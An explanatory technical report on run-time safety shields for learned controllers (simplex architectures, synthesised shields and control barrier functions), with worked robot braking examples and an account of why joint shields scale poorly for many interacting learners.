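# Why Safety Shields From Control Theory Struggle With Many Interacting Learners

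## What a safety shield is and what its guarantee assumes

A safety shield is a component that checks a controller's actions while a machine is running and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The controller may be a neural network, a planning program or a person. Engineers use a shield when the controller works well but nobody can prove that it will never cause an accident. Control engineers also call this run time assurance or safety filtering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the controller was a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The shield, a system called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System), then rolled the wings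 level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Most of the current interest in shields comes from learned controllers. Formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements, works poorly on them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*: the methods do not scale to large models, and correct behaviour is hard to specify for open-ended components. Testing is not enough either. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and no test programme could fly enough hours to confirm that rate. Engineers therefore apply the proof to a smaller component, the shield, which sits between the controller and the machine.

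Three kinds of shield are widely used. A simplex architecture switches to a verified baseline controller when danger is near. A synthesised shield is a precomputed list of the actions allowed in each state. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. The three work differently, but their guarantees take the same form and depend on the same kinds of conditions.

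### Objectives and safety specifications

An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment. The state describes the situation at one moment, for example by giving a position and a speed. A learner is an agent that changes how it chooses actions through training. In reinforcement learning, the most common setting for shields, the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

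A learner's objective is what it is trained or told to achieve. Its safety specification is a separate, formal statement of what must never happen. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a delivery drone that earns reward for reaching its target and loses a little for every step. The drone's safety specification is that it never collides with a building or another aircraft. The drone can meet its objective to different degrees, since a delivery can be faster or slower, but a single crash violates the specification however good the deliveries were.

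Designers build a shield from the specification and a model of the environment, without using the learner's objective. Many designers also add a penalty for crashing to the objective, but a learner may accept that penalty if the expected reward is high enough. The learner also has to try actions to find out which ones are penalized. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

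### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall at speed v, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most a. Under full braking, it stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels a distance of v²/(2a). At 2 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop.

The safe set contains the states that satisfy the safety specification, which here means the robot has not hit the wall. A robot 1.5 m away at 2 m/s is in the safe set, but it will crash because full braking only slows it to 1 m/s by the time it reaches the wall. The smaller recoverable set contains only the safe states from which some available control can keep the system safe forever. For a robot moving towards the wall, these are the states where the remaining distance is at least v²/(2a). At 1.5 m, the highest recoverable speed is about 1.7 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024),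 a paper on bringing control methods to generative AI, treats the gap between the two sets as the field's fundamental problem, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable.

A shield therefore has to check whether each action would keep the system in the recoverable set. Suppose it checks every half second, and the robot is 3 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s. If the learner proposes to hold that speed, the robot will be 2 m from the wall at the next check, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop, so the shield allows the action. If the learner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot will be 1.875 m away, moving at 2.5 m/s, and will need 3.125 m to stop. The shield blocks that action, even though the robot would not hit the wall during that half second.

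The shield secures forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in a set never leaves it. In the example, the margin is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance, v²/(2a). Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant until the robot stops. A shield that allows only actions that keep the margin at or above zero, and otherwise brakes, therefore keeps the robot in the recoverable set indefinitely. Forward invariance is a property of the machine and its controller together. Without the shield, the learner may well drive the robot out of the recoverable set.

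Names for these sets vary in the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and the recoverable set the viability kernel, and they reserve "safe set" for a region that a given controller never lets the system leave. Koenighofer and colleagues compute the recoverable set by solving a game against the environment and call it the winning region. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) names both sets much as this report does, except that its "recoverable" set depends on one chosen backup manoeuvre and a time limit.

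### Why the idea appeals

The argument about the robot uses distance, speed and brakes, but not what the learner is for or how it works. Because the safety argument is about the shield, a team can retrain or replace the learner without repeating the argument. Hobbs and colleagues add that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. This matters most for learned components, because new versions appear faster than anyone could recertify the whole system (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*).

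Users of the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, send in code over the internet to drive real robots in a small arena. Checking every submission in advance would take the staff too long, so they treat the code as a black box and rely on a shield to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues, however, advise against a shield where a simple controller would do, because a shield adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker. They also expect designers to already have some confidence in the main controller.

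### Five conditions

The robot's guarantee has the form "if these things are true, it never hits the wall". Five conditions stand behind it, and behind the guarantee of any other shield:

1. Model: the model covers everything the environment can do.
2. Specification: the safety specification captures the harm that people care about.
3. Feasibility: a safe action always exists.
4. Observation: the shield receives enough information about the state.
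5. No-bypass: every action with an effect passes through the shield.

The wall calculation assumes the robot brakes at 1 m/s². On a wet floor the brakes might deliver half that, and the stopping distance at 2 m/s becomes 4 m. A shield that still uses the old figure will let the robot keep its speed until it is 2 m from the wall, which is too late to stop. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. The usual remedy is to widen the model to cover the worst floor the robot could meet, but then the robot also brakes early on every dry day. Where planning for the worst case is too restrictive, designers can use probabilities and accept a small risk over a fixed period. That guarantee is weaker, and it holds only if the probabilities are right.

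A shield can work perfectly and still allow harm if its specification is inadequate. The rule "do not touch the wall", for example, permits an emergency stop that throws a robot's load across the floor. To avoid this kind of failure, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and their requirements forbid the automatic pull-up during landing and aerial refuelling. A rule that said only "stay away from the ground" would have been dangerous in flight. In changing environments, the constraints may also shift during operation, so that nobody can write them all down beforehand. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main limits of shields that engineers compute before deployment.

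In the wall example, a safe action is always available because a robot in a recoverable state can brake, but the shield can rely on this only if the designer has identified the recoverable set correctly. Kim and colleagues note that a geometric rule such as "stay out of this region" may not guarantee that any available control can prevent a later violation. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on a simulated car on a race track. With a close numerical computation of the recoverable set, all 100 runs ended without a collision. They also tested two control barrier functions built by standard analytical methods. One accounted only for the track boundary, and 68% of its runs were free of collisions. The other combined several constraints with no guarantee that the combination was still a valid barrier, and 86% of its runs were free of collisions. The test involved only one car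 with five state variables, and its designers had a complete model of it.

The safe action also depends on the machine. A ground robot can stop and stay stopped, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep flying, for example in a safe circle. If no safe action exists, computing a shield is formally impossible, and Koenighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement.

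The observation condition concerns the information that reaches the shield. Suppose the robot's range sensor reads 3.5 m but may be wrong by up to a metre either way. Holding 2 m/s for another half second would be safe if the reading were exact, but would lead to a collision if the true distance were 2.5 m, so the shield has to brake. Delay causes a similar problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI* that the body and its surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation. At 2 m/s, a reading that is a quarter of a second old is off by half a metre.

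Wan and colleagues consider two states that produce identical readings, where an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. They prove that the chance of admitting the action in the unsafe state and the chance of withholding it in the safe state add up to at least 1. A shield that admits the action at most 1% of the time in the unsafe state must therefore withhold it at least 99% of the time in the safe one. A better checking rule cannot change this, so the designer needs better sensors, a proof that the unsafe state cannot arise, or actions that are safe in both states.

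A second cable to the motors violates the no-bypass condition and voids the guarantee. Wan and colleagues describe another bypass, in which a rule waives the check whenever the learner reports high confidence. A learner that always reports high confidence can then do anything. People can also bypass a shield. Auto GCAS has an off switch because its requirements include one, and during its development one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to use it. Wide margins help when the model or the sensors are doubtful, but they also make a shield more intrusive, which may lead people to switch it off.

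### Where other learners come in

Suppose a second robot with the same brakes takes the place of the wall and drives towards the first at 2 m/s. The robots can avoid a collision if both start braking while they are at least 4 m apart. If the second robot does not brake, no distance is enough, because the first can stop and still be hit. Which states are recoverable for the first robot therefore depends on how the second one behaves.

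For the first robot's shield, that behaviour is part of the environment. Koenighofer and colleagues put other agents' behaviour in the same part of the model as the effects of wind. In one of their simulations, a drone learns to deliver packages on a grid while a second drone moves around. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds whatever the second drone does. The shielded learner never broke the specification, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

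An assumption that severe is workable only if the first robot has room to escape. In a narrow dead-end corridor, it would leave that robot with no recoverable states, so the designer has to assume something milder, such as that the other robot brakes when it comes within 4 m. If the other robot is a learner, retraining it may make this assumption false, even if nobody changes the first robot or its shield. The freedom to retrain therefore applies only to the shield's own learner. Wan and colleagues limit their result in a similar way. It covers a single gate on the path to the actuators, and the accounting of risk would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels.

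## How the three main shields work with one learner

The robot driving toward a wall shows how each kind of shield makes decisions. As before, the robot moves at 2 m/s, brakes at no more than 1 m/s² and needs 2 m to stop. A learner drives it, and nothing else moves. All three shields keep the distance to the wall at or above the stopping distance. They differ in how much engineers have to work out beforehand and in what they do when the learner proposes an action that fails the check.

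### Simplex architectures

The simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted an alternative to the standard safeguard, which was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. The copies share the same bugs, and voting gets in the way of upgrades because a new version has no effect until it runs on most of the computers, at which point any error in it brings the system down. Simplex instead keeps a trusted controller ready beside the new one. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the design on a chemical vapour deposition system, standard equipment in semiconductor manufacturing.

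*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. A programmer has a slow sorting program that she has verified and a fast one that is too complex to verify. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

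A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha therefore checks only the state the command would put the machine in, and allows the command if the simple controller could still recover from that state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which normally flies with a sophisticated controller and has a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

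A simplex architecture has three parts. The advanced controller, which in the robot's case is the learner, does the normal work. The baseline controller is simple and verified, and here it brakes as hard as possible. The decision module chooses which of the two controls the motors. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same example, a rover whose baseline controller applies maximum deceleration.

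The decision module bases its decision on whether this particular baseline can keep the robot safe from a given state. With full braking, the baseline can do so from every recoverable state, meaning every state where the distance is at least v²/(2a). A gentler baseline that decelerated at 0.5 m/s² would need 4 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the module would have to take control from the learner much earlier.

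The forward switching test determines whether the learner's proposal could take the robot out of that set by the next check. Phan and colleagues list three ways to compute this, including the two described here. If the model is exact, the module can simulate one step. In the earlier example with checks every half second, a robot 3 m from the wall could hold its speed but not accelerate, so if the learner proposes accelerating, the baseline takes over and stops the robot 1 m from the wall. If the outcome of a step is uncertain, the module computes all the states the robot could reach and switches to the baseline if any of them is outside the set.

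The method that needs the least computation ignores the learner's proposal and assumes the worst possible step. If the robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², half a second of full acceleration from 2 m/s uses up 2.25 m of margin. At 2 m/s, the baseline therefore takes over whenever the wall is closer than 4.25 m, even if the learner was about to brake.

In the original design, the baseline then keeps control, and the robot stands 1 m from the wall until somebody intervenes. Phan and colleagues add a reverse switch, which can follow either of two rules. One returns control to the learner once the robot is a chosen distance from the switching boundary. The other simulates the learner for several steps and returns control only if the learner would not trigger another switch to the baseline.

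A learner that would accelerate from rest straight towards a wall 1 m away passes the forward test on its first two half-second steps and fails it on the third. With the forward test alone, the module would return control at once and withdraw it a second later, and the robot would stop right against the wall. A three-step simulation predicts the failed test, so the baseline keeps control. A learner that was going to back away would get control immediately. The choice of rule for returning control does not affect safety, because the module must never return control in a state where the forward test would fail.

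*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the safety guarantees are lost if the baseline is not verified, yet the original simplex papers and many recent ones assume that it is. For a braking robot, verifying the baseline takes a line of algebra. It is much harder for a machine that mixes continuous motion with discrete modes of operation, because the proof has to cover unlimited time. Verification tools usually track approximate sets of states, and the errors accumulate. The computed recoverable set is therefore often smaller than the true one, so the baseline takes over when it does not need to.

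Maderbacher and colleagues deal with this by continuing verification during operation. When the learner proposes a step to a state outside the known set, the baseline takes control, and the verifier then checks whether the baseline could have handled that state. If so, the verifier adds the state to the set, along with every state the baseline would reach from it, and the module no longer interferes there. If not, the verifier looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known set.

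### Black-Box Simplex

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents Black-Box Simplex, a design that needs no advance proof for either controller. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, physical machines under computer control.) The baseline proposes a plan, meaning a sequence of commands, and the decision module checks each plan while the machine is running. The module always stores one plan that has already passed the check.

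The robot starts 3.5 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. The learner proposes to hold that speed for half a second, which would leave the robot 2.5 m away. From there, the baseline proposes to brake fully for two seconds. The module simulates the learner's command followed by the baseline's plan, and the simulated robot stops 0.5 m from the wall. The module therefore allows the learner's command and stores the plan. Half a second later, the learner again proposes to hold its speed. This would leave the robot 1.5 m from the wall, too close for any plan to prevent a crash, so whatever the baseline proposes fails the check. The module discards both proposals and starts the stored plan, which stops the robot 0.5 m from the wall.

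Under this scheme, a faulty baseline can cause unnecessary interventions but not a crash, because its bad plans also fail the check. The paper proves a safety theorem, that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan in store, and a transparency theorem, that the learner keeps control as long as the baseline finds plans that pass. Reverse switching needs no separate rule, since the learner regains control as soon as a new combination of command and plan passes.

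This approach takes more computation at run time because the module has to simulate a whole plan at every check. The simulation is also only as accurate as its model. The module needs protection from faults in two unverified controllers instead of one, for example by running on dedicated hardware.

### Synthesised shields

For a synthesised shield, an algorithm works out in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield looks up the answer at run time. It does not use a baseline controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this approach for learners from an existing method for correcting the outputs of ordinary software.

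The designer first writes the safety specification as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads events one step at a time and moves to an error state when something breaks the rule. The rule "never hit the wall" needs only two states, one for no collision so far and one for a collision. Rules that involve time need more. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The automaton must therefore track how long ago the valve last changed.

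The designer also needs a finite model of the environment. In the robot example, distance comes in multiples of half a metre, speed is 0, 1 or 2 m/s, and each step lasts one second. The learner can brake, which lowers the speed by 1 m/s, hold its speed, or accelerate, which raises it by 1 m/s. The floor is somewhat unpredictable, so the wheels sometimes slip and carry a moving robot an extra half metre.

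The algorithm treats this as a game between the learner and the environment. The learner picks an action, the environment picks whether the wheels slip, and the learner loses if the robot ever crashes. The game assigns no probabilities to slips, so the algorithm assumes the wheels will slip whenever a slip would do harm.

The algorithm finds the safe states by working backwards from the crashes. In the first round, it removes every state from which the environment can cause a crash in one step, whatever the learner does. Braking from 2 m/s to 1 m/s takes 1.5 m, or 2 m with a slip, so the algorithm removes the states at 2 m/s that are closer than 2 m. Braking from 1 m/s to a stop takes up to 1 m, so the algorithm also removes the states at 1 m/s that are closer than 1 m.

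In the second round, the algorithm removes every state from which the environment can force the robot into a state it has already removed. For example, if the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 2.5 m from the wall, braking with a slip leaves it at 1 m/s and 0.5 m from the wall. The third round removes nothing, so the set has reached a fixed point, and the remaining states are the winning region. In this region, the robot is at least 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s and at least 1 m away at 1 m/s. Without slips, the same procedure gives 2 m and 0.5 m, which are the stopping distances from the formula v²/(2a).

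The shield then allows every action that keeps the robot in the winning region, whether or not the wheels slip. For this robot, the complete shield fits in a small table of minimum distances:

| Current speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | any distance | any distance | 2 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 5.5 m | already at top speed |

This shield is the most permissive one that can guarantee safety for the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever it blocks an action, there is some environment fitting the model where that action would bring a non-zero chance of a violation, no matter what the learner does afterwards. They also prove that every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, so the shield never leaves the learner without one.

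The water tank example shows that such a shield can block an action seconds before it could cause a violation. Combining the specification with the model gives a game of 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the inlet from opening when the tank holds more than 93 of its 100 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds at up to 2 litres per second, and nothing may flow out during that time.

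The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game, so the practical limit is the number of states. Koenighofer and colleagues reduce that number by leaving out features that do not matter for safety, such as the temperature or the location of the goal. They report that current methods can handle billions of states.

The proof covers only environments that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by counting any move that the model rules out as a win for the shield. If the real robot's wheels slip by a full metre, the robot may end up outside the winning region, where the table has no allowed action. Koenighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback for these cases, such as braking or choosing the least dangerous action.

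Other shields use probabilities instead of planning for the worst case. Such a shield allows an action if the learner could still act safely enough afterwards to keep the chance of a violation within a set number of steps below a threshold. In one test, a drone flew past buildings on a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps led to faster learning and higher reward than either a zero-risk shield or no shield. But the threshold applies to each decision separately, so a learner that takes a permitted risk at every step may have a total risk above the threshold.

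### Masking actions and replacing them

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. Masking removes the forbidden actions beforehand. At 1 m/s and 3 m from the wall, the learner can choose only between braking and holding its speed. With replacement, the learner chooses freely, and the shield substitutes an allowed action if the choice is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call the two methods preemptive and post-posed shielding. They suggest that under post-posed shielding, the learner could submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield would carry out the highest-ranked safe one.

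Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. Replacement works with any controller, including one that has finished training. During training, however, the reward comes from the substitute action, so the designer must decide what reward to assign to the action the learner proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the unsafe proposal or crediting it with the substitute's reward. Crediting it gives the learner no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, and punishing it discourages such proposals but may not eliminate them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training under either option.

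Phan and colleagues compared two training methods on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to keep upright. One group of learners trained with replacement and learned only from the safe substitute. The other received a penalty for each unsafe proposal, after which a safe controller ended the run. Both groups used the same two learning algorithms and trained for a million steps. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the learners trained with replacement proposed an unsafe action in every run, and the penalised learners never did. A learner can therefore have a perfect record with a shield and still be unsafe without it, although the task was small and a different way of assigning rewards might have helped the learners trained with replacement.

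The same researchers use penalties to retrain a learner inside a simplex architecture. While the baseline controller is in control, the learner keeps proposing actions that the machine does not carry out. A separate module simulates each proposed action for one step and penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. The learner should then trigger fewer switches once it regains control.

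### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) works with continuous motion instead of a table. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. For the robot, a suitable h is the margin from the first example, with d as the distance to the wall:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who worked on invariant sets in the 1940s. His theorem concerns systems whose motion is already determined. Such a system never leaves the set exactly when h is not falling at any point on the set's edge. Some later methods extended the rule from the edge to the whole set and required that h never fall at all. For the robot, that would mean braking fully whenever it moves towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. The modern condition lets h fall, but more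 slowly as the margin shrinks:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Ames and colleagues allow any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero, but a constant multiple of h is the simplest choice. The condition keeps the system in the set because h cannot fall any further at the edge, where it is zero. Inside the set, h can shrink toward zero, but no faster than exponential decay. With α = 1, a robot that starts with a margin of 2 m has at least 0.74 m left after one second and 0.27 m after two.

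To turn this into a limit on the learner, let u be the robot's acceleration. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. With a = 1 m/s² the condition becomes −v(1 + u) ≥ −αh. For a robot moving towards the wall, this means

u ≤ αh/v − 1

At 2 m/s, the highest permitted accelerations are:

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 2 |
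|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |

With α = 1, the robot can no longer speed up at 4 m, and it has to brake at half strength at 3 m and fully at 2 m. A larger α leaves the learner free for longer and then makes the robot brake harder.

The shield changes the learner's command as little as possible. At each moment, it solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared quantity to minimise and linear constraints to satisfy. It finds the u that minimises (u − u_L)², where u_L is the learner's proposal, subject to the CBF condition. With only one number to choose, the answer is the smaller of the proposal and the limit. At 3 m with α = 1, the limit is −0.5 m/s², so a proposal of 1 m/s² is reduced to −0.5 m/s², and a proposal of −0.8 m/s² is left unchanged. For a vehicle with steering and throttle,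 the solution is the permitted combination closest to the proposal. The constraint is linear only if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, which Ames and colleagues assume throughout.

At 3 m, a simplex architecture would let a learner hold its speed for another half second, but it would brake fully if the learner requested acceleration. The CBF intervenes earlier but more gently.

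Changing a command as little as possible can leave a robot safe but stuck. If its target lies directly behind a pillar, the permitted command closest to "straight ahead" may be to stop. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists such deadlocks among the method's open problems, along with infeasibility, where no available command satisfies the constraint.

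The condition also assumes continuous enforcement, whereas a real shield runs at intervals. With α = 3 and the robot moving at 2 m/s, 3 m from the wall, the formula permits an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². If the robot keeps that up for half a second, it will be 1.94 m from the wall at 2.25 m/s and need 2.53 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

Kushwaha and Biron give a version for systems that act in steps. In terms of the margin h used here, it requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − η) times its current value, where η is between 0 and 1. This rule blocks the acceleration because the next margin would be negative. With η = 1, it only requires that the next margin not be negative, which for this robot is the same as the forward switching test in simplex.

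### Finding a valid barrier function

The robot's h works because the robot can always satisfy the condition by braking fully. Full braking (u = −1) makes dh/dt zero, which is at least −αh whenever h is not negative. A more obvious choice of h may not have this property.

The most obvious choice is the distance itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not include the acceleration the learner controls, so the condition does not limit that acceleration directly. Ames and colleagues describe a standard extension that also uses the second derivative of h. With both of its adjustable constants set to 1, the extension keeps v no greater than d and limits the acceleration to at most d − 2v.

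The limit v ≤ d fails when the robot is 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s. The robot satisfies the limit but needs 8 m to stop. The constraint requires an acceleration of −3 m/s², and the brakes can deliver only −1 m/s². No available command satisfies the constraint, so the quadratic program has no solution and the robot will crash. The extension assumes that the machine can produce whatever acceleration the formula requires. Functions not guaranteed to be valid also led to collisions in the race-track test by Wang and colleagues.

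When the controls have limits, Ames and colleagues recommend starting from an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard or swerving. They define h as the smallest distance the machine would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. For full braking, this gives d − v²/(2a), the function used above. Under mild mathematical conditions, they prove that h is a valid CBF and that the manoeuvre always satisfies the constraint inside the safe set. The manoeuvre serves the same purpose as the baseline controller in simplex, except that the shield uses it to define the safe set's boundary and may never carry it out.

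For more complicated machines, the designer may have to simulate the manoeuvre and compute how the result changes with each state variable. This becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. Another approach is to assume that h is a polynomial and use an optimisation program to search for one that meets the conditions, but the resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary.

Ames and colleagues also prove that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the condition pulls it back, because h then has to rise. This works only if the controls are strong enough to make h rise as fast as the condition requires. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, the robot's margin is −0.5 m, and with α = 1 the formula calls for an acceleration of −1.25 m/s². The robot cannot brake that hard, so it cannot get back into the set.

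### What each shield proves and what it assumes

The three methods ask for different things from the people who build them:

| | Simplex architecture | Synthesised shield | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A verified baseline controller | A finite model and a specification automaton | Known dynamics and a valid h |
| Work at each check | Predict the next step | Look up the allowed actions | Solve a quadratic program |
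| Response to an unsafe proposal | The baseline takes over | Mask it or substitute an allowed action | Make the smallest sufficient change |
| Proof that a safe action exists | Yes, if the baseline is verified | Yes, throughout the winning region | Yes, if h is valid within the control limits |

These methods can prove only feasibility among the five conditions behind every shield's guarantee, and the proof depends on the model. Black-Box Simplex also establishes feasibility, but during operation, by keeping a plan that has passed the check. In all the designs, the machine has to start in a state that the proof covers.

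Each proof assumes, but does not show, that its model covers everything the real machine can do. The simplex proof uses a model of how the machine responds to the baseline, the safety game uses a finite model of the environment, and the CBF condition uses equations of motion.

A shield also relies on the assumption that its specification covers everything that matters. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated 108 drives for each method they tested, with faulty commands that made the car skip required checkpoints, enter restricted zones or use up its budget for the trip. A simplex shield that monitored only driving safety worked as specified, but it detected none of these faults because the mission rules were not part of its specification. The car completed its mission in about 44% of drives, the same as with no shield. With a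 monitor that also checked the mission rules, the figure rose to 73%.

A third assumption concerns what the shield can observe. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers receive the full state of the system. They note that a controller with partial information can often reconstruct the rest from past readings and actions, but that this is prone to error. A synthesised shield needs only the features in its model, but those features must be correct. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

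The no-bypass condition depends on how engineers build the system around the shield. Sha lists three properties they need to verify separately. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. Sha proposes, for example, putting the simple controller on its own programmable chip, where a fault in the operating system cannot reach it.

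## Why a shield for all agents grows too large, and what splitting it loses

When several learners share a space, the most direct protection is a joint shield, a single shield that observes every agent's state and restricts their joint action (the list of actions they all take in one step). The algorithm for synthesising the shield works as it does for one robot, except that all the agents together count as one player in the game against the environment. The safety proof also carries over, because a team of robots is mathematically one machine with many motors.

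*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) adapted shields to teams of learners. Its joint shield corrects an unsafe joint action by changing as few agents' choices as possible. Suppose two robots stand in neighbouring cells of a corridor, and the right-hand one proposes to move left while the other proposes to stay. The shield makes the right-hand robot stay too, and only that robot receives a penalty. On four grid maps with two learners each, the shielded pairs never collided. Without a shield, the same learners still sometimes collided on every map after 1,000 training episodes. Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. With a simpler learning method, the agents on two of the maps stopped pursuing their targets to avoid the collision penalty.

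### How the joint shield grows

On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, one robot has 100 positions, and at each step it can stay or move in one of four directions. With k robots there are 100ᵏ states and 5ᵏ joint actions, and the backward search may have to examine every joint action in every state.

| Robots | States | Joint actions | Combinations to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
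| 3 | 1 million | 125 | 125 million |
| 5 | 10 billion | 3,125 | 31 trillion |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 9,765,625 | about 10²⁷ |

At one bit per combination, the finished table for five robots would fill nearly four terabytes. Koenighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle up to billions of states, which on this grid means four or five robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a joint shield for more than two agents on their maps.

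A simpler model helps with small teams. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis computed a joint shield for two robots from their relative positions alone, so that one shield served four different maps. The synthesis took about five minutes on a laptop and produced 71,130 states before they removed duplicates. In a second task, where the agents had momentum, it produced 170,348 states before that step.

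Tracking only the robots' relative positions reduces the number of states little once there are many robots. Any arrangement of robots fits on the 10-by-10 grid in at most 100 places, so ignoring its location divides the number of states by at most 100. Ten robots would still have at least 10¹⁸ states.

### The cost of running it

Even if the designers could finish the table for ten robots, the shield would need the position and proposed action of all ten at every step, and would have to send ten answers back before any robot moved. Melcer and colleagues point out that earlier multi-agent shields assume instantaneous communication with a central coordinator, which many environments cannot provide. Any delay uses up safety margin, as it does with a slow sensor, and two robots driving towards each other use it up twice as fast.

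Lost messages are harder to handle than late ones. In the corridor, both robots may safely move left together, because the left-hand robot vacates the cell the other enters. If the left-hand robot misses its message and stays, a joint action the shield approved ends in a collision. Under a joint shield, the observation and no-bypass conditions therefore depend on a network as well as on each robot's own sensors and cables.

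The problems of computing a joint shield and running it need separate solutions. Computing the shield faster does not remove the need for a network to run it, and a design that runs without a network may still require computing the joint shield first.

### Shields for regions and for groups

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried to avoid the growth by dividing the space. Each of their factored shields controls whichever agents are in one region, such as a block of 3 by 3 cells. An agent can cross a border only if both the shield it is leaving and the one it is entering allow the move. Otherwise it stays where it is. Because the move may be refused, the shield it is leaving lets no other agent into the agent's cell until that agent has left.

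In two navigation tasks with four agents, too many for a joint shield, learners with factored shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Learners without shields averaged about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. Factored shields did cause some delay at the borders. On one of the two-agent maps, the agents needed 14.0 steps on average with factored shields and 12.0 with a joint shield.

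The saving depends on how many agents meet in one region. In a 3-by-3 block, each robot can be in one of nine positions or outside the block, which gives 100 states for two robots and 10 billion for ten. Designers must set the maximum number of agents a shield can handle before they compute it. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) conclude in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factored shields bring no significant gain unless very few agents ever interact.

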